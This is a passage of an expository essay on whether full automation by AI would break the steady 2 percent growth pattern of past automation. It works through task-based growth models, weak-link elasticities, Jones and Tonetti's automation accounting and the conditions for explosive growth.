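# Does Full Automation Break the Pattern of Past Automation? Growth Models and the Limits of Precedent

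## Past automation, steady growth and the case for a threshold

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software. It has gone on for at least two centuries, and economists have built a large body of growth theory around it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of whether that history is any guide to what happens if machines come to do every task in an activity.

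Any answer has to fit the steadiness of US economic growth, which has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that printed Jones's essay, reviews the history of that period. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was only starting his experiments with electric light. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet all came later, and many of them automated parts of scientific research as well as parts of ordinary production. The Great Depression and the Second World War appear as bumps in average income per person, but none of these inventions visibly changed the long-run growth rate.

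Work changed much more than growth did. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) traces American occupations back to the 1880 census, when more than 40 percent of workers farmed. Fewer than 2 percent do so today. Nearly half of all workers had blue-collar jobs in 1960, and about 20 percent do now. Secretarial and back-office jobs have lost more than half of their share of employment since 1990. Professional jobs have grown from under 10 percent of employment in 1880 to about 45 percent. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the automation to come. A substantially larger share of the population has a job today than in 1964.

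Steady 2 percent growth could mean that the great inventions had no effect on the growth rate, or that each one arrived in time to stop it from falling. Jones raises the second possibility in the slides of a May 2026 talk and calls it pessimistic but possible. On that view, AI would be the latest great idea and would keep growth at 2 percent a while longer.

### The argument from precedent

Many people draw a forecast from this record, and the reasoning behind it has three steps.

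1. AI is a form of automation: it moves tasks from people to software and machines.
2. Past automation, from the threshing machine to the computer, left growth at about 2 percent a year and left people in work.
3. So AI will leave growth at about 2 percent a year and leave people in work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, supports step 1. It treats AI as the latest form of a process at least 200 years old, and counts as an advantage that historical experience can then discipline the modeling. For step 2, The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reports that trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy never passed 3 percent a year, even with mechanized farming, steam, electricity and computers. The article concedes that growth can accelerate, since it was once close to zero.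 Deming and colleagues use precedent more narrowly, to predict speed. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting twenty years after Edison's light bulb, and they infer that any disruption from AI will also take decades.

The reply disputes the move from step 2 to step 3. Every past machine left something for people to do. According to a history of automation and jobs in Quartz (2026), earlier waves of automation took over specific, bounded tasks, while judgment, creativity and the handling of ambiguity stayed with people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that if 90 percent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 percent. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, illustrates the remark with a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so has more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. This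 is a good account of 90 percent automation, but it doesn't apply at 100 percent, when no part of the job is left for the lawyer to do.

Step 2 therefore needs a qualification. Past automation left growth and employment intact *while output still needed people for at least one task*, and step 3 follows only for AI that also leaves people such a task. This is the case for a threshold, a value of some named variable at which a conclusion drawn from precedents stops following. The obvious variable is the share automated, *a*, which is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Automation is partial at every value below 1 and full at *a* = 1.

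The effect of automation depends on whether *a* is the automated fraction of one occupation or of the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) observe in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that elevator operators, typists and travel agents were once common, and that software and simple machines now do most of their work. In single occupations like these, *a* has come close to 1. But the typists could move to other work because the economy as a whole was still far from full automation.

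The reply is also weaker than it may look, because it removes a reason to expect 2 percent growth beyond the threshold without offering another estimate. Predicting what happens at *a* = 1 requires a theory of how output depends on tasks.

### Tasks and weak links

A production function is an equation that relates inputs to output. In the versions used here, inputs go into tasks, and the tasks combine into output. Aghion and colleagues start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which one unit of labor does one unit of a task until the task is automated, and one unit of capital (machines, buildings, software) does it after that. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil. The task has stayed the same, but farmers once did it by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

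How much a better tractor helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take a farm with two tasks, tilling and harvesting, and set σ at one half. The standard production function then reduces to

output = 1 / (1/tilling + 1/harvesting)

With two units of each task, output is 1. Ten times as much tilling raises output to about 1.8, and even infinite tilling raises it only to 2. Harvesting has become a weak link, meaning an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output however well the farm does the other task. Output has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below one. When σ is exactly one, the farm still needs some harvesting, but output has no ceiling. With equal weights on the two tasks, a hundred times as much tilling then gives ten times the output. When σ is above one, the farm could produce output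 without any harvesting.

Most of the models discussed here put σ below one, in large part because of the history of computing. Jones notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. His slides add that software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

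Weak links also explain how an economy can come very close to full automation while growth stays steady. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so *a* climbs toward 1 but never reaches it, and growth settles at a constant rate. Workers end up with a tiny share of the tasks but still collect about two-thirds of total income, because what they do is both essential and scarce. The simulation leaves out all technical progress except automation, an assumption that Aghion and colleagues consider too extreme. Even so, it shows that a long run of steady growth is compatible with an automated share of 0.99, so the threshold may be hard to see coming in growth statistics.

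### Reinvestment and research

An accumulable input is one that people can increase by reinvesting output. A corn farmer can sow part of the harvest to grow more corn next year, and a steel company can use its steel to build another mill, but neither can turn its product into more workers by next season. As long as people do at least one essential task and σ is below one, the size of the workforce caps output, however much is reinvested in machines. If machines do every task, all inputs are accumulable and that cap disappears.

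The idea production function relates research effort and existing knowledge to new knowledge. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it in a common form:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology (unrelated to the share *a*), Ȧ is the rate at which *A* grows, and *R* is research effort. The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ, at most one, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. When β is above zero, each further increase in *A* by a given percentage takes more research effort than the last.

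For example, if both exponents are one and the research team stays the same size, the team adds the same amount of knowledge every year. If the first doubling of knowledge takes ten years, the next takes twenty and the one after that forty. To keep growth steady, the team has to double in size whenever knowledge doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, stable progress has required ever more research effort. Tadepalli lists two examples from AI research. Developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they train on and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and nobody can make either of those gains a second time.

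Aghion and colleagues think an artificial researcher might partly avoid the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, since a machine could absorb far more existing knowledge than a human can in a career. But if ideas are harder to find because the easier ones have already been found, a more capable researcher would not change which ideas are left.

AI adds a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research effort, which produces better AI. When the loop is strong enough for AI progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power, economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

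### What machines take over, and what people predict from it

Writers on this subject often say "full automation" without specifying which of three things they mean. Full automation of goods means that machines do every task in making goods and services, though human scientists might still invent things. Full automation of ideas means that machines do every task in research of all kinds, including choosing and running laboratory experiments. Full automation of AI research is much narrower, and could happen while chemists, nurses and builders all kept their jobs.

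It could also happen soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues caution that wording matters here, since a company may have AI that could do all of its research at no extra cost but still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

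People also use precedents to predict three different outcomes: the growth of output, wages and jobs, and the pace of AI progress. These outcomes can change at very different rates. The computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Income growing at 2 percent a year would have risen by about 15 percent over the same seven years. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI becomes very good at improving AI but little better at the rest of the economy's work. Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that if physical tasks remain essential, an explosion in machine intelligence might have only modest direct effects on the production of goods.

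In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, which he attributes to the job including tasks other than reading scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over every task in their job. Precedents about jobs can also fail well before full automation. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), AI reverses past trends and favors occupations with lower pay and less education. A forecast based on past automation may therefore be right that people will keep working but wrong about which people will do well.

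### Two kinds of explosive growth

Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but both the growth rate and output are finite at every date. An example is an economy whose growth rate doubles every generation forever, from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and so on.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. If output takes twenty years to double, then ten, then five, with each interval half the last, infinitely many doublings fit within forty years. Natural laws would presumably prevent this. Aghion and colleagues mention the thermodynamic limit on the efficiency of power plants, which no amount of intelligence removes. A Type II result is best taken as a sign that growth would continue until it reached whatever limits exist.

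In their models, full automation of goods combined with continuing technical progress leads to Type I, and full automation of ideas leads to Type II unless diminishing returns are too strong. With σ equal to one, even partial automation can be enough for Type II, which suggests that *a* = 1 may not be the only threshold that matters. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the parallel case in which AI capabilities, rather than output, go to infinity in finite time. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck elsewhere in the loop could prevent it.

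Economists draw three different conclusions from these same ingredients. Some think past automation remains a good guide, because tasks that still need people will keep growth near its old path for decades. Others think automating the last task changes how growth works, because people are no longer the weak link and reinvestment can increase every input. A third group thinks the strength of feedback matters more than the last task, because AI progress could accelerate by itself while people still do part of the research, and could slow down even after machines do all of it.

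## The view that past automation remains a good guide

Someone can rely on precedent without thinking that AI is a minor technology. A better argument is that weak links kept growth steady even while earlier machines improved very quickly. To quantify this, Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate how much of US productivity growth since 1950 came from automation, and use the result to judge what AI could add.

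Jones and Tonetti are still revising their estimates. In an abstract from February 2026, they put one central estimate at 5 percentage points a year or more. In version 0.4, from March, they put it at 3 points and warn on the title page that the numbers may change. They issued a newer version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November.

### What automation contributed to growth

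In version 0.4, either a worker or a machine can do any task, and a firm switches to the machine once it costs less. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so weak links bind harder than on the farm with two tasks, where σ was one half. The quantity they want to explain is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labor. In US private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They split it as follows:

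productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − labor improvement)

Improvement here means getting better at a single task, as when a robot makes more welds per hour. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

To fill in this equation, they needed to know how fast tasks had moved from people to machines, which government statistics don't cover. They considered hiring research assistants to comb the literature, but used a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, instead. The model listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, limited to tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and the average over all tasks gave the share automated, *a*. In private business,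 *a* rose from 0.33 in 1950 to 0.55 in 1975, 0.72 in 2000 and 0.81 in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people would still be doing half of their 2023 tasks in the early 2060s.

The next step is to correct the usual productivity data for workers changing tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then gets more labor, so output per worker rises even if nobody has become better at anything. A standard measure of labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year over the period. With σ at 0.3, the movement of workers accounts for 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves a baseline of roughly −0.1, so the whole 1.2 percent must have come from machines. Since capital received 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a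 year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in all six sectors that Jones and Tonetti examined, and 9.5 points in computers.

These gaps are minimums on the assumption that machines tend to take over tasks that use at least as much labor as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. As a check on the finding that people have barely improved, they note that a college graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

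They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the third of tasks they already did. The output of those tasks becomes so plentiful that hardly any income goes to the machines. Capital's share of income in 2023 is about zero instead of 42 percent, further improvements in machines add almost nothing to productivity, and private business loses 87 percent of its productivity growth. If automation stops in 1987 instead, retail and software lose half of their growth since then, and car manufacturing loses 57 percent.

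This is the best evidence for the view, because it shows that past growth came mainly from machines taking on more tasks. Without that, improvement at their existing tasks would have added little. Likewise, an AI system that goes from good to superhuman at writing code would add little to growth, as in the frozen economy, unless it also spreads to tasks that people now do. But the same accounting implies faster growth if AI spreads to new tasks faster than earlier machines did.

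Even within this model, there is no single figure for how much of past growth was due to automation. Jones and Tonetti show that switching from a worker to a machine adds nothing to growth at the moment it happens, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February seminar, puts automation's contribution at "around half". The 87 percent figure is so high partly because the freeze starts in 1950, so the lost improvements accumulate over seven decades.

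Jones and Tonetti also vary their assumptions. For private business the results are:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, percent a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over labor, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost if automation stops in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

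A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. Changing σ alters the size of the result but not the conclusion, since even at σ = 0.1 the freeze removes 57 percent of growth. The last column shows a more serious problem. If the language model overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lead of machines over labor almost disappears, and in the software sector it turns negative. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how accurately the model identifies which tasks machines did in 1957. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the process many times to see how much the model's answers vary, which would catch random error but not a consistent bias.

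### What infinitely good machines would add

The same model gives a simple formula for the most that AI could add by mastering a limited set of tasks. Divide all tasks into a group *M*, which machines will come to do infinitely well, and a group *H*, which stays as it is. Write *k* for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below one. Output *Y* then follows

Y^(−k) = m·M^(−k) + h·H^(−k)

where *m* and *h* are fixed weights. With σ at one half, *k* is 1, and this is the equation for the farm, with tilling as *M* and harvesting as *H*.

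In competitive markets, the share of costs that goes to the first group, *s*, equals that group's share of the sum on the right. Now let *M* become infinite. Because its exponent is negative, its term falls to zero, and only the fraction 1 − *s* of the original sum remains. New output Y′ therefore satisfies Y′^(−k) = (1 − s)·Y^(−k). Solving for the gain gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

On the farm, tilling accounts for half of costs and the exponent is 1, so infinite tilling doubles output, as before.

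If *s* is software's 2 percent share of output, the formula gives a gain of about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, matching Jones's figure, but less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then consider a much larger case, the automation of all work that a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume this cognitive work earns half of labor's income, or one-third of total income. The formula then gives a gain of 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (they report 18) and 50 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output rises 3.4-fold.

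The Korea Times' opinion article *From AI boom to economic bust* (October 2026) makes a similar case with simpler arithmetic. Manufacturing, law and banking account for about a fifth of the US and British economies, so if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20 percent. With weak links the gain would be smaller, since at σ = 0.3 even infinite productivity in a fifth of the economy would raise output by only about 10 percent.

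These are all one-time gains in the level of output, so their effect on annual growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A 19 percent gain spread over thirty years adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Spread over ten years, it would add 1.7 points and nearly double the US growth rate for that decade.

### How strong are the weak links?

Everything in the formula except *s* depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti draw on two kinds of evidence for setting it at 0.3.

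The history of computing is one piece of evidence for this view. Although computing power has grown, computers' share of income is slightly smaller than a generation ago. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A task's share of costs is its price times the quantity people buy, divided by total output. When σ is below one, people buy more of a task as its price falls, but not enough to offset the lower price, so total spending on the task falls.

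The fall in computing's share is good evidence that σ is below one, but weak evidence of how far below. In the model at σ = 0.3, a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would cut the share of a fixed set of computing tasks by a factor of about 200. The actual share fell by less than a third from its peak. In the model's terms, the observed share combines two effects. Computers became cheaper at their existing tasks, which lowered the share, but they also kept taking over new tasks, which offset much of that fall.

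The other evidence comes from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. A 2022 survey of this literature by Gechert and colleagues found an average elasticity of 0.3, while Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should exceed σ, because a firm facing higher wages can also hand more tasks to machines, which σ leaves out, so each is an upper bound on σ. An upper bound of 0.3 supports the baseline value or a lower one, but 0.7 would allow a much higher one. At σ = 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 2.6, compared with 1.19 at σ = 0.3.

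The published estimates all imply that weak links exist, but they differ on how much those links matter once AI has mastered a third of the economy. They differ little for software, because even at σ = 0.7, infinite software would add only about 5 percent to output.

### Research and the forecasts

Research is also a chain of tasks, and Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) applied the reasoning about cost shares to it in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI is automating research and development.

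In this model, unautomated tasks and diminishing returns can together limit how much AI raises growth. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up half of research costs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one half. Effective research effort then only doubles. In the idea production function, Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and β = 3, both from earlier studies. Knowledge at first grows twice as fast, but diminishing returns gradually bring growth back to its original long-run rate. Knowledge ends up about 26 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed (a factor of the cube root of 2).

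The best-known forecast in this tradition came from Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (May 2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result, to calculate the gain for the whole economy as the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks (Liang, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, roughly "Who wants to experience mass unemployment?"). Within weeks, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

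Acemoglu's figure now looks like a forecast about the AI of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. If AI caused even half of that increase, it added as much in one year as Acemoglu predicted for ten. But the evidence is weak. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded a firm that helps companies adopt AI, concedes that the data are noisy, and The Decoder points out that spending on data centers could account for much of the growth. His figure also includes gains from extra capital, which Acemoglu's excludes.

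More recent forecasts from economists who stress bottlenecks are well above 2 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding. They call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Conversable Economist expects only modest effects in the medium term. Jones thinks that growth could eventually pass 5 percent if AI removes nearly all the weak links. (He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, an arrangement that he and the company began to discuss after he had finished his essay.)

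Growth of 4 or 5 percent would itself break with 150 years of US history. On this evidence, the lesson worth keeping from past automation is that unautomated tasks hold back the gains from automated ones. The historical growth rate of 2 percent is a much weaker guide, and the people who best understand this mechanism have mostly stopped using that rate as a forecast.

### Why full automation may not arrive

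The formula gives a finite gain as long as people keep some share of the work. There are two arguments that they will, one about time and the other about money.

One argument is that technologies spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), argues that AI changes the economy only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, however fast laboratories develop it. Jones (2026) takes the name for this scenario from their work in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay. He notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency.

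Part of the delay comes from reorganization. Brynjolfsson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology must first redesign their processes, train employees and build new lines of business. Measured productivity falls during that phase and rises later, which is why a capable technology can be missing from the growth statistics for years. Slow diffusion makes *a* rise more slowly, but it gives no reason for any task to stay with people permanently, so *a* can still reach 1.

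The argument about money could apply even after diffusion is complete. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to buy for a task, with people handling whatever the system can't. The cost of accuracy rises steeply as it approaches 100 percent. Suppose each halving of the error rate costs ten times as much as the one before. Cutting errors from 8 percent to 4 percent spares people 4 percent of the work. Cutting them from 2 percent to 1 percent costs a hundred times as much and spares people only 1 percent of the work. At some point the firm does better to stop buying accuracy and keep some staff.

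Li and colleagues apply this to computer vision, where good cost data exist. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 people with expertise in those tasks how much accuracy each one requires. For a firm that builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for only about 11 percent of the wages spent on these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run as well as a transitional stage.

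Their own results limit that conclusion. Much of the expense is the fixed cost of developing a system, and when one service sells the same system to every firm, each firm pays a small part of it. The share worth automating then rises sharply, and firms that adopt the system typically automate most of the task. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point into a theory in which AI's advantage over labor depends on the scale of use. General-purpose models tend to increase that scale because a developer trains them once for thousands of uses. Computing costs also fall over time, so firms stop closer to full automation.

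Even so, this argument requires only a small part of a task to remain unautomated, since the last 1 or 2 percent can still be a weak link. That part must be essential, and there must be no way to redesign the task to avoid it. The cost of accuracy doesn't establish either condition.

### Objections to measuring from today's economy

Both the accounting and the formula begin with tasks and costs as they are now. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this approach. It shows that the gains from automation depend on how the steps AI can do cluster within a workflow, as well as on how many there are. It also finds that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighboring steps. Two offices with the same cost shares could therefore gain very different amounts, and an office that rearranged its work around AI could gain more than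 one would predict from its old accounts.

The formula for infinite automation also holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work. But if machines took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they all moved into physical work and were as productive there as their old pay implies, labor in physical tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 total output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Few of them would make the switch that smoothly, so the gain would be smaller than 48 percent, but it would still exceed 19 percent if any of them switched.

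In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in the Jones and Tonetti model improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have strong incentives to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. He also doubts that parameters estimated from forty or more years of data will still hold, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Finally, the model treats workers and machines as substitutes within a task, but in practice people often use AI to do a task jointly, so better machines could raise human productivity in the bottleneck itself. Coey grants that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build, and he does not quantify their effects.

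The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but disputes the pace. The data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay with people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. That forecast depends on robots with roughly human abilities arriving around the end of this decade. It rests mostly on extrapolating from software benchmarks to physical work, whereas the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year was measured, though the measurement is shaky.

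Cost shares also change as automation proceeds, so the effect of further automation changes even if σ and every other parameter stay the same. Once machines do cognitive work infinitely well, it costs nothing, and the remaining tasks account for all spending. Suppose machines then do half of those remaining tasks equally well. That half made up a third of the original economy, as cognitive work did, but its cost share is now one-half. At σ = 0.3, automating it therefore adds 35 percent to output, compared with 19 percent for the first third. For the final third, *s* equals 1, and the formula gives no finite answer.

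## The view that automating the last task changes how growth works

The formula gives no finite answer for the final third because no scarce task is left to limit output. Economists who expect full automation to change how growth works accept that weak links kept growth steady in the past. Using the same equations, they find that once people stop being a weak link, growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines.

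### Why labor limits output before the last task

Aghion and colleagues divide production into many equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction *a* of them, and the economy spreads its capital, *K*, evenly over these. People do the rest, and the economy spreads its labor, *L*, evenly over those. With σ at one half,

output = A / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

where *A* is the level of technology. Suppose that *A* is 1, there are 100 workers, and machines do half of the tasks. With 100 units of capital, output is 200. With 1,000 units it is about 364, and with 10,000 about 396. Extra capital shrinks the first term in the denominator toward zero but leaves the second unchanged, so output never reaches 400. Labor has become the scarce input. If *a* stays fixed, growth eventually falls to the rate that better technology and a larger workforce can sustain.

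Automating more tasks raises the ceiling on output. When machines go from doing half of the tasks to three-quarters, the same capital is spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets less. But the 100 workers have half as many tasks to do, so each human task gets twice as much labor, and the ceiling rises from 400 to 1,600. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation makes labor go further and spreads capital more thinly, which they call surprising because one might expect it to make capital more productive. Automation therefore raises output only while an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labor.

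Compared with an economy in which people do everything, the ceiling is higher by a factor of

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Part of this gain comes from the automated tasks becoming free, which multiplies output by (1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). That is the earlier formula for infinitely good machines, with *a* in place of the cost share. The rest comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − a). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the ceiling both with and without this movement. For several values of *a*, output can rise at most by these factors:

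| Share automated (*a*) | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, workers move | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | no ceiling |
| σ = 0.3, workers move | 2.7 | 27 | 720 | no ceiling |
| σ = 0.5, workers stay | 2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | no ceiling |

If the automated tasks were free, the actual gain would lie between the two versions, because a displaced accountant can do some of the remaining jobs but not all of them. The table starts from an economy without machines, but the rows where workers move also apply where capital is already abundant. There, they show how far the ceiling rises when machines take over that share of the tasks people still do.

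The ceilings on output rise without limit as *a* approaches 1, so automating the last task causes no sudden jump in how rich an economy could become. At 30 percent growth a year, output would take 25 years to reach a ceiling of 720 times its starting level. An economy that is 99 percent automated could therefore grow for decades much like a fully automated one. They would differ in the long run, when the remaining human tasks would limit output in the partly automated economy.

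Growth on the way to full automation depends on how the pace of automation is changing. If σ is one half, automated tasks are free, and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year, the ceiling on output rises by 2 percent in the first year and by 4 percent at the halfway mark. Going from 90 to 91 percent automation raises it by 23 percent, and going from 98 to 99 percent quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow, steady automation would end in very fast growth.

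In the US, by contrast, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over a roughly constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks, about 1.7 percent a year, so the share of all tasks newly automated each year shrank over time. At σ = 0.3, that pace raises the ceiling by a steady 2.4 percent a year. The same model therefore explains why past growth was stable and how it could accelerate if the pace of automation rose.

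### What happens when machines do everything

At *a* = 1 the term for labor disappears from the production function, which becomes

output = A × K

People can invest output to make more capital, which is now the only input needed to produce output. The growth rate of capital is the share of output invested, times *A*, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Capital then grows by 5 percent a year, even without new workers or ideas. If technology also improves by 2 percent a year, output per unit of capital, *A*, doubles every 35 years. Capital growth then rises to 15 percent after 35 years and 35 percent after 70, an acceleration called a Type I explosion.

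The example also shows that full automation need not bring fast growth immediately. If a unit of capital produced only a quarter of a unit of output a year, new machines would only replace old ones, and growth would require better technology. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025) make the same exception for very unproductive machines and for economies that save almost nothing. They also consider whether people would respond to fast growth by saving less. Under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration.

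Trammell and Korinek answer the argument that firms will keep some staff because the last bit of automation costs too much. Suppose a robot that can do any job has a fixed price. As technology and capital raise the value of an hour of human work, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than a worker, and its advantage keeps growing. Full automation therefore only requires that such a robot be possible at some finite cost. This is a good reply for the very long run, but it doesn't establish when the robot would become cheaper, and it assumes that the cost of the last few points of accuracy doesn't rise as fast as the value of human time.

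Labor can also stop being the scarce input while people still do a few tasks, if automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues note this possibility for an economy in which *a* climbs toward 1 without reaching it. In the example above, with technology held constant, capital grows by at most 5 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling rises faster than that if machines take over more than 3.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about twice the historical pace. The economy then has too few machines for all the tasks they could do, and growth depends on how fast it can build more. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives such a path in a model where machines improve at their tasks as data accumulate. Even with σ below one, automation spreads quickly enough to outweigh the weak links, and production ends up relying entirely on capital. This result follows from assumptions about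 how useful data are, so it shows that such a path is consistent with weak links but not that the economy is on it.

### Automating research alone

Full automation of ideas has a different threshold, because research can run into diminishing returns after the last researcher has left. Aghion and colleagues analyze it with two equations:

Y = A^θ K^k L^(1−k)

Ȧ = K A^φ

The first equation describes the production of goods, which still requires people. Knowledge enters with exponent θ and capital with exponent *k* (unrelated to the *k* in the formula for infinitely good machines). In the second, machines do all the research, so capital replaces research effort. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in the idea production function given earlier. The lower φ is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

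If θ = 1 and *k* = 1/3, a 1 percent increase in knowledge raises output by 1 percent, and with a constant investment rate capital eventually rises by the same percentage. The extra capital raises output by another third of a percent, which leads to more capital, and so on. In total, capital for research rises by 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 percent, and the general formula is θ/(1 − *k*) percent.

But research has become harder. To keep knowledge growing at its previous rate, research needs (1 − φ) percent more capital. Growth explodes if the loop supplies more than research needs, so the condition is

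θ / ((1 − k)(1 − φ)) > 1

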